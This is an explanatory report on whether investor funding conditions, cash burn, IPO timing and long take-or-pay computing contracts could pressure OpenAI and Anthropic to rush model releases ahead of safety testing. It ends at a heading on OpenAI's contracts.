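# Fundraising, cash burn and investor conditions as pressure on AI release schedules

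## How do AI companies pay for themselves, and how long would their money last?

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models and sells access to them. The two best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Unlike Google and Meta, neither has an older, profitable business to fund it. They pay for chips, data centers and staff partly with revenue from customers and partly with money they have repeatedly raised from investors.

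This dependence matters for safety because the company itself largely decides when a model is ready for release. Testing a model for dangerous abilities or unreliable behavior takes time. A company that needs money may be tempted to shorten the testing, since a new model attracts customers and growing sales attract investors. A company may also rush because of what competitors have done or may do. That pressure could exist without any outside investor, just as financial pressure, which comes from needing cash or having to meet investors' terms, could exist without any competitor. How strong financial pressure can get depends partly on how much cash a company has and how quickly it spends it, both of which can be measured.

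### Funding rounds, loans and stock market listings

Most of the investors' money has come through funding rounds, in which a company sells new shares, or rights to shares, at an agreed valuation (the price the deal implies for the whole company). In late May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which includes the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The new investors therefore received about 6.7% of the company. At half that valuation, the existing owners would have given up about 13.5% for the same $65 billion.

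Investors do not always pay the whole sum on signing. They may promise it in instalments, called tranches. Tranches often carry funding conditions, which are events that must happen, sometimes by a set date, before the investor has to pay. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, and Amazon have both attached such conditions to money for AI companies.

A company can also borrow. Lenders receive interest rather than shares, so the owners keep their stakes, but the company has to repay on schedule whether or not its products sell. Borrowing is expensive for OpenAI because it has no credit rating from the major agencies, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). Sometimes a company with stronger credit can guarantee the debt. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors traced about $35 billion of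 debt to a separate vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt. Companies can also raise money through convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares. Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic through such notes between 2023 and 2025.

The largest single source of money is usually an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. In the United States, the company must first file a Form S-1, which describes its business, finances and risks, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The process takes months, so a company that expects to run short of cash cannot rely on a quick IPO. Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft. It published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, and its shares began trading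 on November 19, more than five months after it announced the draft.

### What OpenAI burns, loses and earns

OpenAI is still private and publishes no regular accounts. Outsiders learn about its finances from documents it gives to investors and from people who talk to reporters, so the figures are less reliable than those in a public filing. They are also easy to misread because news reports switch between cash burn, operating loss and annualized revenue, which measure different things.

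Cash burn is the cash a company pays out minus the cash it takes in over a period. OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), which cited people familiar with the company's finances. The 2026 figure is roughly 80% above OpenAI's earlier forecast, which implies a forecast of about $25 billion and an overrun of about $20 billion. The overrun is as large as the funding round OpenAI was struggling to close the week the story appeared.

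Dina reported that OpenAI, in a July 2026 presentation, projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates after paying for equipment and other long-lived assets, so negative free cash flow is roughly the same as burn. The projection averages $55.6 billion a year, more than OpenAI now expects to burn in either 2026 or 2027. It predates the news of the overrun, so the two sets of numbers may not be exactly comparable, but they suggest that OpenAI expects its most expensive years to come after 2027.

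Operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed revenue. Unlike cash burn, it includes some costs that use no cash. Two figures for OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 are in circulation, $10.9 billion and $13.5 billion, and both are right. The Wall Street Journal took the lower one, an "adjusted" loss, from investor documents. It leaves out the shares that OpenAI gives its employees as pay, which came to $2.6 billion in the quarter according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial site's account of the Journal's reporting. Including those shares gives the $13.5 billion that the Financial Times published. Paying staff in shares reduces the existing owners' share of the company but uses no cash. The higher figure is therefore better for judging whether the business covers its costs, while the lower one is a closer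 guide to how long the cash will last. Even the lower figure differs from cash burn, partly because a company pays for servers when it buys them but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts.

OpenAI's adjusted loss can also be described as growing or shrinking, depending on whether it is measured in total or per dollar of revenue. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, while the adjusted loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The loss per dollar of revenue therefore fell from about $1.50 to about $1.09.

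A company's net loss can be far larger than its operating loss, mostly for bookkeeping reasons. OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $60.4 billion, nearly three times its operating loss of $20.92 billion, on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to figures that the writer Ed Zitron reported and Cape Fear Advisors analyzed. Most of the difference between the two losses came from instruments OpenAI had issued that convert into shares. When the company's value rises, what it owes the holders becomes more valuable, and accounting rules require it to book the increase as a loss even though no cash changes hands. In the same accounts, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing its services, went to Microsoft, which is also one of its investors.

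Annualized revenue takes recent revenue, usually one month's, and scales it up to a year. OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September, but its actual revenue for 2026 is likely to be about $35 billion. Both figures can be true of a growing company, but annualizing magnifies whatever happened in the chosen month, and people can dispute which revenue to count. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the $50 billion was $20 billion below what OpenAI had told investors a month before. Revenue in the first three quarters came to about $22.4 billion, so the annual forecast leaves some $12.6 billion for the fourth. That is almost exactly three months at September's pace, so the forecast assumes little further growth before the new year.

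OpenAI forecasts that its revenue will triple to about $105 billion in 2027. If we treat revenue as cash, which is only approximately correct, its cash spending would rise from about $80 billion in 2026 to about $145 billion in 2027. The expected burn of $40 billion is the gap between that spending and revenue, so a modest shortfall in sales would increase it substantially. If sales were 20% below forecast and spending went ahead as planned, the burn would be about $61 billion.

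### Anthropic's cash and its IPO

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because they come from its S-1, and US law makes a company liable for false statements in that filing. In it, Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The filing also describes a share structure that gives the founders much of the control.

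Anthropic's finances in the first half of 2026 look very different depending on the measure. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, mostly from revaluing convertible notes, the same effect as at OpenAI. Its operating loss was $693 million, and it took in more cash than it spent. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports $3.93 billion of cash from operations and $482 million of capital spending, which leaves free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. The net loss alone would wrongly suggest that Anthropic was in deep trouble.

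Reported figures for Anthropic's cash holdings differ somewhat. Tully put cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, and *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue* (Blake, 2026) gave $112.4 billion. The figures most likely differ because they include different kinds of investment alongside cash. The differences hardly matter for the comparison with OpenAI, because all three figures imply that Anthropic had spent only a small part of the money investors had given it. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) observed that only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held larger reserves at the end of June.

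*Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, even though revenue rose from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion (also discussed in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company attributed the swing mainly to $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter.

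Anthropic's loss of $567 million is very small next to OpenAI's $13.5 billion. The revenue figures, $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, overstate Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This difference doesn't affect the losses, because a company that counts a partner's share as revenue must also count it as a cost.

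Published totals for what Anthropic's IPO raised range from $81 billion to well over $100 billion, and the share counts in the closing announcement by Anthropic (2026) explain the differences. The basic offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.3 billion, which is the total in The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) and other early reports. The underwriters, the banks that sell the shares to investors, also used their full option on another 147 million shares, which brought the offering to $93.5 billion. Of this, $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and about $2 billion went to existing shareholders who were selling their own stock. Separately, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. The offering and this private sale total $119.5 billion, so a report of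 "more than $100 billion" must include the private sale. Anthropic itself received about $117.6 billion before fees.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. By early December the company's market value had fallen to $1.4 trillion, below the $1.5 trillion at which it had listed and well short of the $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion that commentators had expected in October. The fall did not affect Anthropic's cash balance, because the company had already sold its shares, but it mattered more to OpenAI, which had not.

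### OpenAI's autumn 2026 round

In September 2026 OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but demand fell short. By the start of November, Tangermann (2026) was reporting in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* that the company had missed its fundraising goals. OpenAI cut the target to as much as $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and by November 11 it had also put off any stock market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

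Even the smaller round did not fill on time, and at the beginning of December OpenAI gave investors longer to commit. It had secured about $11 billion in a "first close", in which a company signs up the investors who are ready and keeps the round open for the rest. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relayed these details from the Financial Times, along with the new date for the IPO, the first half of 2027. One financial adviser told the newspaper that none of its wealthy clients had shown interest, and that existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting".

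Investors were reluctant partly because of OpenAI itself. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, wrote that they complained that its finances were opaque and that it was spending cash too quickly, and that they had not forgotten the $20 billion revision to its annualized revenue. But conditions had also worsened across the market. AI stocks were falling, and Anthropic, despite far better results, had to accept a lower price than it had hoped for. Landymore adds that OpenAI used to have little trouble raising more than it asked for, so its difficulty that autumn was unusual.

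Nearly all the accounts of the round in early December agree because they rely on a single Financial Times article and its unnamed sources, some of whom also own shares in Anthropic. The broad facts, a smaller target and a later listing, also appear in the November reports, and there is no strong reason to doubt them. The remarks about arm twisting and absent clients deserve more caution, since people negotiating a price have an interest in talking it down.

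While OpenAI's listing is delayed, its shares can't be sold on the public market. Two investors told the Financial Times that the company might have to go public at less than $1.25 trillion unless the mood improved soon. Anyone who buys into the private round now would then own shares worth less than they paid, so potential buyers have a good reason to wait.

### How long $20 billion lasts

Runway is how long a company's cash would last at its present rate of burn, calculated by dividing the cash by the monthly burn. At $45 billion a year, OpenAI burns $3.75 billion a month, so a completed $20 billion round would cover about 5.3 months. At the 2027 rate of $40 billion a year, or $3.33 billion a month, it would cover six months. The table shows the same calculation for the amount OpenAI had secured by early December and for its original target, and also includes the average rate in the July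 projection.

| New money | At $45 billion a year (2026) | At $40 billion a year (2027) | At $55.6 billion a year (July average, 2026–2030) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 billion (secured) | 2.9 months | 3.3 months | 2.4 months |
| $20 billion (reduced target) | 5.3 months | 6.0 months | 4.3 months |
| $30 billion (original target) | 8.0 months | 9.0 months | 6.5 months |

These figures estimate how long the new money alone would last. They leave out the cash OpenAI already holds, any instalments earlier investors still owe, and whatever it can borrow, so they do not show that OpenAI would run out of money by the summer of 2027. They also assume an even rate of spending, whereas OpenAI's spending sped up in the second half of 2026. They do show how short a time each round would last at the present scale of spending. They also help explain the size of the round. If the $40 billion is spread evenly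 across 2027, OpenAI will burn $20 billion in the first half of that year, when it now plans to list.

Raising the money also takes time. OpenAI began this round in September and was still looking for investors in early December. At the average rate for 2026, it burned about $11 billion in those three months, roughly the amount it had secured. A round that takes three months to fill and pays for five or six months leaves two or three months before the company has to start on the next one. Covering the $278 billion in the July projection with $20 billion rounds would take 14 rounds in five years, or about one every four months. Larger rounds, an IPO or more debt would let the company raise money less often, but each also depends on investors' opinion of the company at the time.

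In almost any month, the recent results of a company in this position matter to someone deciding whether to invest. When OpenAI presented its third quarter to investors in November, its president, its chief financial officer and a product leader all spoke on the call. Bloomberg attributed the recovery in revenue to new models, steep price cuts and a push into AI agents, which carry out tasks on a customer's behalf. A model release can therefore improve the results on which the next funding round depends. This gives OpenAI a motive to release models early, but it is not evidence that the company has acted on that motive.

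Anthropic, by contrast, had no runway in the strict sense in late 2026, because its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. The $122 billion it held at the end of June and its IPO proceeds add up to about $240 billion before fees, which would last more than five years if it began to burn cash at OpenAI's 2026 rate. But it may well need the money, because it has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and infrastructure.

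## What have investors required, and what happens when a deadline is missed?

The runway figures above leave out promised instalments, and investors could in principle use the conditions on those instalments to set the pace of releases. Most funding agreements are private, but two large ones are partly public. SoftBank summarized its March 2025 agreement with OpenAI for its shareholders, and Amazon filed its own February 2026 agreement, with several passages blacked out, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Neither public text mentions a specific model or release date. The conditions concern OpenAI's corporate form, a stock market listing and a milestone that Amazon has kept confidential.

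### SoftBank's condition of March 2025

On March 31, 2025, SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI and planned to pass $10 billion of that on to other investors. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out two payments. OpenAI would receive $10 billion in April. In December it would receive up to $30 billion if it had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, and only $10 billion if it had not. Missing the deadline would have cut the round from $40 billion to $20 billion. The deadline could be extended to early 2026 "in certain circumstances", which SoftBank did not describe.

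An economic waterfall is a set of rules for who receives a company's profits, in what order and up to what limit. OpenAI's was unusual because a nonprofit controlled the business. Investors and employees were paid first, up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in. For the earliest investors this cap was 100 times, so someone who had invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Later investors had lower caps, and everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Recapitalizing the waterfall meant replacing these capped claims with ordinary shares, which entitle their owners to a percentage of the company however valuable it becomes.

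A cap on returns matters only to investors who expect enormous returns, as SoftBank did. Its announcement described OpenAI as the partner closest to achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The form of its investment also gave SoftBank a reason to want OpenAI to restructure. Until then, SoftBank held only "convertible interest rights", which would become preferred shares in the new company, and then common stock if OpenAI went public. The preferred shares would give SoftBank the right to get its original investment back before ordinary shareholders received anything.

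The $20 billion at stake was close to OpenAI's entire operating loss for 2025. Ghaffary (2025) observed in *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value* that this gave the company an incentive to restructure quickly. But the penalty was softer than it appears. Ghaffary's source said that the reduction was optional for SoftBank and that OpenAI could look for other investors to fill the gap.

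To meet this condition, OpenAI needed lawyers, its existing investors' agreement, and regulators who would not intervene, rather than a model release. In late October 2025, OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum listing the conditions on which the state would not object. The nonprofit had to keep the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors, and the new company had to share the nonprofit's mission. A safety scandal that summer would probably have made the attorney general harder to satisfy. If the deadline affected OpenAI's releases at all in those months, it may have given the company a reason to be careful.

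### How SoftBank came to pay

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, about two months early. The Information reported that SoftBank's board had already approved the second instalment on the condition that the restructuring went through, which suggests SoftBank expected OpenAI to succeed.

SoftBank then had trouble finding the money. *SoftBank races to fulfill $22.5 billion funding commitment to OpenAI by year-end* (Wang, Uranaka and Hu, 2025) described how the company sold its whole $5.8 billion stake in Nvidia and $4.8 billion of its shares in T-Mobile US, and cut staff. Its investment arm, the Vision Fund, almost stopped making other deals, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, had to personally approve any above $50 million. SoftBank could also borrow another $11.5 billion against its shares in the chip designer Arm. A week before Christmas, OpenAI had still not received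 the $22.5 billion.

The $22.5 billion arrived on December 26, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). The round totaled $41 billion, with $30 billion from SoftBank and $11 billion from other investors, who paid $1 billion more than planned. SoftBank then owned about 11% of OpenAI.

In the same weeks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company was declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT and would delay other products. Wang and colleagues attributed the code red to the progress of Google's rival Gemini models. The unpaid $22.5 billion does not seem to have been the reason, because OpenAI had already met the condition and the payment depended on SoftBank's ability to raise cash.

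### The October 2024 round

OpenAI had already accepted a restructuring deadline in an earlier round, when it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion in October 2024. According to press reports at the time, it had two years to become a more conventional for-profit company. The reports differed on what would happen if it missed the deadline. Some reported that investors could ask for their money back or renegotiate the price, while others reported that the investment would turn into debt. The contract is not public, so it is unclear which version is right, or whether investors could choose between the two.

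Either version would have differed from SoftBank's condition, which let SoftBank withhold money it had not yet paid. The October 2024 investors had already paid, and a company that is burning cash has probably spent such money by the time investors ask for it back. Repaying $6.6 billion could therefore have forced OpenAI to raise new funds at short notice, just after failing at something its investors cared about. Turning the investment into debt would have avoided the immediate repayment, but OpenAI would then have owed a fixed sum however the business performed.

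The earlier investors' two-year deadline, counted from October 2024, would have fallen in October 2026. SoftBank's deadline was about nine months sooner and put three times as much money at risk, so it was the one that mattered after March 2025. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, after using only about half of the time the earlier investors had allowed, so they never had occasion to demand repayment over a missed deadline.

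### Amazon's terms of February 2026

On February 27, 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. It was to pay the first $15 billion on March 31, subject to ordinary closing conditions. A separate commitment letter covers the remaining $35 billion. The letter is attached to Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), the form on which US companies report major events.

The letter sets out three ways the $35 billion could reach OpenAI. Amazon could buy some or all of the shares at any time "in its sole discretion". It had to buy all the remaining shares within five business days of hearing that a "Mandatory Funding Event" had occurred, but the definition is blacked out. It also had to buy them if OpenAI was about to list its shares in the United States.

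OpenAI could have received Amazon's money before the listing. After filing a confidential draft S-1, OpenAI had to notify Amazon at least six weeks before the expected listing. Amazon then had to pay four weeks after that notice or five business days after OpenAI published its S-1, whichever came later. If OpenAI had followed the timetable of Anthropic's IPO and given notice early enough, Amazon would have paid more than two weeks before the first trade.

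Amazon would pay the same price in each case, about $688 a share, even if the public offering went badly, so OpenAI could collect the full $35 billion without achieving any particular valuation. If the listing or the secret milestone came about and the other conditions held, the letter also let OpenAI ask a court to make Amazon buy the shares.

Amazon's obligation could also lapse. It would end on December 31, 2028 if Amazon had not bought all the shares by then, or earlier if either company validly terminated a joint collaboration agreement that the two signed on the same day, which covers services that use OpenAI's models. Amazon also did not have to pay if OpenAI had agreed to sell itself, had entered insolvency proceedings or had failed to obtain regulatory approvals. Other conditions are blacked out, including two under the heading "Commercial Agreements" and one about unnamed "Specified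 Events". If a Specified Event occurred before a listing and had not ended a year later, the commitment would lapse.

The secret milestone drew the most speculation. Two days before the signing, *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (Sharma) relayed a report by The Information that the $35 billion would depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing a listing. The companies were still negotiating, so the final wording may differ. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, took a remark by Altman as a sign that the milestone was not AGI: "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." But Altman was talking about deals that end at AGI, as a clause in Microsoft's contract provided, and his remark does not rule out a payment that falls due at AGI.

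### Why Amazon paid early

Amazon completed its $50 billion investment in OpenAI without waiting for either event. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* took the payment dates from a filing of July 31, 2026. Amazon invested $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and the last $21.3 billion after June 30. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon gave no reason for paying.

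The best available explanation comes from unnamed sources in a Financial Times article, which 张 summarizes in Chinese in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. The sources said that OpenAI had not reached the technical milestone either, and that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April. Microsoft had previously had almost exclusive control over the sale of OpenAI's models through cloud services, and had considered legal action because the Amazon deal might breach its contract.

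The new contract removed that obstacle, and by April 28 OpenAI was making its models available through Amazon's servers. In exchange, OpenAI gave up its share of the revenue that Microsoft earns from OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). The sequence fits the explanation given to the Financial Times. Amazon sells computing and AI models to businesses, and it completed its investment once it could offer them OpenAI's models.

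A higher valuation is a weaker explanation for the decision. OpenAI's reported valuation in late July was about $852 billion, little more than the sum of its $730 billion valuation before the February round and the money raised in that round. Amazon therefore had no obvious gain to collect. It also didn't need to hurry to secure the February price, which the letter had fixed until 2028.

Amazon had the right to buy at any time, so it did not have to waive the listing or the milestone. It may have waived other conditions, but the published text does not show whether it did. Perhaps one of the blacked-out conditions concerned the dispute with Microsoft, in which case Amazon paid once OpenAI had met it.

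The early payment mattered later in the year, when OpenAI put off its listing until 2027. If Amazon had still been holding the $35 billion, the delay could have postponed money equal to about nine months of cash burn at the 2026 rate, and OpenAI would have had a much stronger financial reason to list quickly.

### The 2026 instalments from SoftBank and Nvidia

Amazon was one of three large investors in the February round. SoftBank and Nvidia promised $30 billion each, bringing the three companies' total to $110 billion. Under the terms Sharma relayed, SoftBank and Nvidia would each pay in three instalments over the year. The report mentions no event that had to happen before these payments.

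Instalments of this kind are due on set dates and appear to carry no other conditions. Until the full sum is paid, the company has reason to stay on good terms with the investor. But if the investor has no right to refuse payment, a late product does not put the money at risk. IFR (2026), a trade magazine on capital markets, reported that Nvidia's investment came with a commitment from OpenAI to buy more Nvidia chips. Nvidia was therefore asking for purchases, which do not directly affect when a model comes out.

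If SoftBank and Nvidia kept to this schedule, they had little of their $60 billion left to pay when OpenAI struggled to fill its autumn round. That would help explain why OpenAI needed new money so soon after raising so much.

### How the terms could affect releases indirectly

The table sets out the funding conditions that put OpenAI's money at risk.

| Agreement | Money at stake | What had to happen | Deadline | What happened |
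|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 round | $6.6 billion, already paid | Restructuring | October 2026, as reported | OpenAI restructured in October 2025 |
| SoftBank, March 2025 | $20 billion of $40 billion | Restructuring | End of 2025, or early 2026 in some cases | OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and SoftBank paid the last of its share on December 26 |
| Amazon, February 2026 | $35 billion of $50 billion | A US listing or an undisclosed milestone, unless Amazon chose to pay sooner | End of 2028 | Amazon paid in full by July 31, 2026, with neither event reported |

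A company can meet any of the public conditions without releasing a model on a particular day. The conditions could still affect releases indirectly, most obviously through the listing, because a company has the same motive to improve recent results before an IPO as before a funding round. In April 2026 Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as "fighting to maximize their business" before their likely IPOs. A company in that position has a reason to release a model before the quarter that its prospectus will cover.

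Amazon's clause probably added little to this motive. OpenAI had almost three years to list, and it would have received the same $35 billion from a weak offering as from a strong one. At the burn rate described in the previous section, it would have needed new money well before 2028. A listing also gives a company a reason to avoid a harmful or embarrassing release, because new shareholders would quickly sell after one.

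OpenAI's product promises to Amazon link funding to release schedules more directly. The two companies agreed to build software that lets AI agents keep their memory and context from one task to the next, and OpenAI said it would launch within a few months. Amazon announced on the day of the deal that they would also develop customized models for its own applications. The $35 billion would have lapsed if the collaboration agreement had ended. If Amazon could have ended that agreement because OpenAI delivered late, a product delay could have cost OpenAI the investment.

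The collaboration agreement is not public, as GeekWire noted, so nobody outside the two companies can say what the grounds for ending it are or whether Amazon had that right. The commitment letter defines a "Material Breach", but the definition is blacked out. Even a strict delivery date would not necessarily have made OpenAI rush a new frontier model, since it could have delivered the agent software using models it had already tested and released. Customized models would have needed some new testing, though less than a model with new abilities.

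If the secret milestone was a technical test of AGI, OpenAI might have met it with a model used only internally. That would have encouraged faster research, and perhaps a generous interpretation of the results, without requiring a release. A milestone defined by revenue or users would have put more direct pressure on product launches. The public evidence does not show which kind it was, and since Amazon paid anyway, the definition may never be disclosed.

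The restructuring may have the longest-lasting effect. It removed the cap on investors' returns, so they now gain from every additional dollar of profit, and those with influence over the company have more reason to press for growth. It also cleared the way for the listing on which Amazon's money later partly depended. But the nonprofit kept its power over the board, so the change did not formally give investors control over what OpenAI releases. The restructuring may affect for years how the company weighs speed against testing, but it can't explain the release date of a particular model.

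### Would an investor enforce a missed deadline?

OpenAI met SoftBank's deadline and the one from October 2024, and Amazon's deadline was still more than two years away when it paid, so none of these cases shows what an investor does when a company misses a deadline. The contracts allow some severe responses, but there is a good argument that investors with large stakes would rarely use them.

An investor that withholds money from a company it partly owns reduces the value of its own shares. SoftBank's 11% of OpenAI was worth about $80 billion at the February 2026 valuation of $730 billion. If SoftBank had refused a later payment and the news had lowered OpenAI's value by a tenth, it would have lost about $8 billion on paper. Amazon also had a commercial interest to protect, because it wanted OpenAI's models for its cloud customers. The commitment letter allowed Amazon to waive the conditions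 on its obligation to pay, and OpenAI would probably not have objected.

SoftBank had an even simpler reason to pay in December 2025, since it had agreed to buy at a valuation of $300 billion. Wang and colleagues reported that OpenAI was by then discussing a new round at close to $900 billion. If OpenAI had missed the restructuring deadline and SoftBank had cut its second payment from $22.5 billion to $10 billion, SoftBank would have saved $12.5 billion but given up shares worth about $30 billion at OpenAI's February price, assuming that the failure to restructure had not lowered that price. Giving up that much because the restructuring was a few months late would probably not have been worthwhile. SoftBank would more likely have extended the deadline, perhaps in return for better terms.

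This argument depends on OpenAI's value having risen since the agreement. If it had instead fallen by a third, to $200 billion, the same $12.5 billion would have bought shares worth only about $8.3 billion. A missed deadline would then have given SoftBank a way out of a bad purchase, or at least the leverage to demand a lower price. Other investors would have been reluctant to provide the money instead, for the same reason. So an investor is most likely to insist on a condition when the company is doing badly and has few other sources of money. The large payments of 2025 and 2026 came while OpenAI's valuation was rising or holding steady, so they are weak evidence of how SoftBank or Amazon would have behaved in a slump.

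An investor may also ask for something in return for a waiver, such as more shares, a larger order for its chips or a better commercial agreement. OpenAI gave up revenue to settle with Microsoft, and the settlement reportedly persuaded Amazon to pay. OpenAI could do this without changing any model's release date. Another investor might care more about a product it wanted to sell, and might agree to wait for a listing if the product came sooner.

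The possibility of a waiver can extend the pressure to parts of the business that the contract doesn't mention. A company that has met a clear condition can demand its money, in court if necessary. If it has missed the condition and hopes for a waiver, payment depends on the investor's general opinion of the business. Managers may then try to improve everything the investor can see, including sales and recent product launches.

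Release decisions depend on what managers expect at the time. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI could not be sure that SoftBank would be lenient, even if leniency looks likely in hindsight. But OpenAI would have protected its $20 billion by finishing the restructuring, not by releasing a model earlier.

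## What do long computing contracts do to the cost of waiting?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity from other companies, under contracts that can run for ten years or more. Many of these are take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. A company owes the same payments whether it releases a model or holds it back, so the payments are not themselves a cost of delay. The contracts matter mainly because they use up cash that could otherwise fund the company during a delay.

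### Anthropic's contracts

The version of its S-1 that Anthropic filed on November 2, 2026 lists commitments to spend at least $276.2 billion with three cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) breaks this down into $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It can also leave the Microsoft contract for breach, and can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

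Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also runs large data centers, are much looser. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), SpaceX disclosed in May that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Those terms are now out of date. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), citing the S-1, notes that the price rises to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December, and that the total could reach $120.5 billion. Either side can still leave on 90 days' notice, but neither can give that notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, so Anthropic could be free of both by about the end of May 2027 at the earliest.

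Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year at full delivery. By Sean's arithmetic, its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year combined. Anthropic could stop paying SpaceX within a few months of giving notice, which would remove slightly more than half of what it owes the four companies in an average year.

| Buyer and supplier | Amount | Period | Can the buyer leave? |
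|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Must pay any shortfall |
| Anthropic, Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach; must pay any shortfall |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Only for breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it has not delivered |
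| Anthropic, SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from January and March 2027 |
| OpenAI, Microsoft | $250 billion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, Amazon | $138 billion | Eight years | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, Oracle | 6 gigawatts of capacity | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The table leaves out some of Anthropic's largest plans. Sean mentions more Google chips for 2028 to 2031, at an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. InterCapital, an investment firm, listed about 3.5 gigawatts of Google chips that Broadcom will design and supply from 2027 through 2031. Data center contracts often measure computing capacity by the electricity it uses, and a large nuclear power plant produces roughly one gigawatt.

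The total of Anthropic's computing commitments depends on the date and on what one counts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports at least $475 billion of cloud purchases in the October filing. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports $321.4 billion of leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not begun. Together they come to $796 billion, which is probably how Mowshowitz arrived at roughly $800 billion. The total rose to $895.4 billion in the November 2 filing and $900.9 billion in the November 10 filing.

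Not all of the $895.4 billion is firm. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), $213.8 billion of it either carries a right to terminate or depends on something that has yet to happen, such as a supplier raising the money to build. Only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion falls within the $69.8 billion that Anthropic expected to pay in the year to September 2027, so most of the flexibility comes later.

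### OpenAI's contracts and its forecasts

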